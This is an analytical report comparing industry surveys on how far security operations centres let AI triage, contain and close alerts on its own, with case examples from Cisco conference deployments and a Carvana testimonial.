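Confidence in AI triage is 97% in one survey and 37% in the other. Torq surveyed CISOs and SOC leaders, whereas Bromiley's respondents were mostly practitioners, which may explain part of the difference. It is a little odd that more of Bromiley's respondents trust AI to respond to an incident alone than to confirm that there is one, since a SOC wants to avoid responding to false alarms. They may have been thinking of responses that begin after a person has confirmed the attack.

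Torq's figures for use are also hard to reconcile with Darktrace's. Torq reports that 37% of SOCs use AI for containment, while Darktrace reports that only 14% let it act independently. Either most SOCs that use AI for containment require approval, or the two samples are very different. Torq doesn't say how many of its respondents require approval for containment.

Respondents commonly say that better explanations would make them more willing to rely on AI. In Darktrace's survey, 74% were limiting AI's autonomy until its output became easier to explain, yet 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. They may need better explanations to let AI act than to read its advice, or they may be citing explainability as an easy reason for a more general distrust. Torq's respondents also put transparency first, with 46% saying it would build their confidence, ahead of privacy protections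 at 41%. In Prophet's survey, privacy was narrowly the top barrier at 44%, with poor explanations at 41% and accuracy at 32%.

An agent can give a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict, so a team that has measured recall has a stronger reason to remove an approval step than one that finds the agent's reports convincing.

Splunk reports that 84% of organizations in the Omdia survey describe their current approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented, but 56% believe they can have a fully autonomous SOC within three years. Many of that 56% may still expect people to have a substantial role, since Splunk's own "trusted autonomous SOC" keeps human oversight.

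### Most users report some value, but few report a lot

How much further teams go will depend partly on whether they think AI has been worth the money. In surveys from companies that sell AI, almost all respondents report benefits. Rapid7 reports that 97% of 500 security professionals saw positive outcomes. SentinelOne's *The Path to the Autonomous SOC* covers a 451 Research survey of 611 North American respondents. Of these, 96% ran AI at the two lowest levels of a maturity scale, and 99% of that group already saw improvements in incident response and remediation.

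SOC-CMM, which publishes a model for measuring SOC maturity, surveyed about 200 SOCs between January and March 2026 and found less enthusiasm for AI than the vendors did. The Hacker News (2026) reports that about 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the remaining 71% said some value or none. These results don't necessarily contradict the vendors' surveys, because a team that got a small benefit could report "some value" to SOC-CMM and "a positive outcome", which sounds larger, to a vendor.

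According to the same article, use of copilots grew 145% in a year and use of agents grew 118%. Without a starting point, readers can learn little from these figures about how common either is. Growth of 145% could mean a rise from 4% of SOCs to 10%, or from 20% to 49%. In *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes* (2026), SOC-CMM calls its year-on-year results "relatively short term".

The security vendor Conifers contributed the article, which argues that the most satisfied 10% of SOCs succeed because their AI connects every stage of their work. The article gives no figures to support this claim, and Conifers had launched a product that does this a month earlier. The most satisfied group is also only about 20 of the 200 SOCs sampled. The article also reports that teams using off-the-shelf AI without customizing it get the least value. This is more plausible, since researchers in two SOCs found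 that analysts used AI tools more after the tools were changed to suit local work. But teams that customize their tools may also have more skilled staff, who would get more out of any tool.

In Prophet's survey, 72% of AI users had tried to build their own tool, and 46% of those had dropped it, replaced it with a commercial product or never got it into production. They reported almost the same time savings as AI users in general.

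### Size, sector and region

There is little good evidence on how autonomy varies between kinds of organization. Darktrace breaks down its autonomy figures by job, and its sample excludes organizations with fewer than 500 employees. Torq says that leaders of every seniority, company size and country want much the same thing, a unified and explainable AI system, but this describes what they would like to buy rather than how much they let AI do.

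In SOC-CMM's results, in-house SOCs, managed providers and mixed arrangements reported almost identical benefits from AI. The Hacker News says this was true across regions and sectors. Teams could still report similar benefits while giving AI very different levels of autonomy. For example, a bank that uses AI only to summarize cases and a retailer that lets it disable accounts might both report "some value".

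The SANS SOC survey drew heavily on some sectors and on the United States. Of its 444 respondents, 81 worked in cybersecurity, 71 in banking and finance, 61 in technology and 43 in government, and 209 worked for organizations headquartered in the United States. Security companies probably adopt new security tools sooner than hospitals or schools, so use across all sectors could be lower than 79%.

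Managed service providers make small organizations especially hard to classify. In Darktrace's survey, 85% of respondents preferred to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. A 40-person company that hires a provider may have no AI of its own, even though the provider's software closes most of the company's alerts. The company's IT manager might not know how autonomous its SOC is.

### Automation that surveys miss

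The surveys probably undercount the fully automated model because their questions are about AI. Respondents might not think of playbooks, antivirus programs or mail filters as AI, or might not think of antivirus programs and mail filters as part of the SOC.

Suppose a company's mail filter quarantines 2,000 messages a day and its antivirus software blocks 30 files. Its analysts also approve five containments that an AI agent proposed. The SOC manager would probably tell Darktrace that AI acts with human approval, but software took more than 99% of the day's blocking actions without it. Another manager with identical tools might count the mail filter as AI and say that AI acts independently.

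Executives could also overstate automation. If a company buys a product that can contain attacks automatically but leaves that feature switched off, an executive who remembers the sales presentation might still report that AI acts independently.

The surveys here rely on what people say about their SOCs, and none reports checking the answers against logs or settings. Vendors could answer much of the question from product logs. For example, they could count how many customers had automatic containment switched on last month, and how many containments ran with and without approval.

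Tines' *Voice of Security 2026* (2026), based on a Sapio survey of 1,813 security professionals, concludes that manual work remains high even as AI adoption accelerates. Automating one task can leave an analyst's other tasks largely unchanged, and checking the AI adds new work.

### Teams that changed how much they delegate

Reports from named teams are scarce, and most come from vendors. One of the more detailed, *Machine Speed, Human Judgment* (Oppenheimer, 2026), describes a temporary SOC that Cisco and its subsidiary Splunk ran at the 2026 Cisco Live Americas conference. The SOC protected a network for more than 20,700 attendees. AI agents reviewed incidents, summarized the evidence and recommended next steps, while analysts validated the findings and decided on the response.

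The team automated more of the work for one kind of incident. It saw 43,322 usernames and passwords sent over the network unencrypted, from 686 devices or accounts. In some of these cases, software notified the attendee and closed the incident without an analyst looking at it. This was a sensible place to start because the evidence is clear and a mistaken notification wastes a minute of the recipient's time. Oppenheimer doesn't say how many cases the software closed or whether any notifications were wrong.

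Cisco also helped protect the network at the Black Hat USA conference that year. Cisco (2026) says its team prepared to test tools for building agents, along with AI-assisted workflows for triage, gathering evidence and handing over cases. People remained responsible for the final decision. Removing people is unusually hard at Black Hat because the conference runs more than 100 training courses, where activity that would alarm an ordinary company is normal. An agent that isolated every machine behaving like an attacker's could shut down a class.

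Engineers at one online platform told the Black Hat conference that they had given up unconstrained autonomy for their agents. This is a clearer case of withdrawal than Cisco's work at Black Hat, where Cisco doesn't report giving agents more autonomy and then taking it away. Keeping agents within set bounds is a smaller change than going back to human approval for every action, and the engineers' remark doesn't show what had gone wrong.

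Carvana, an American online car dealer, is at the other extreme. Its CISO, Dina Mathers, says in a testimonial on Torq's website that Torq's AI "now handles 100%" of Carvana's tier 1 alerts. Tier 1 work usually ends with closing an alert or escalating it, so she could mean that the software closes most of these alerts without anyone reading them. She could also mean that the software investigates every alert and an analyst signs off on the result.
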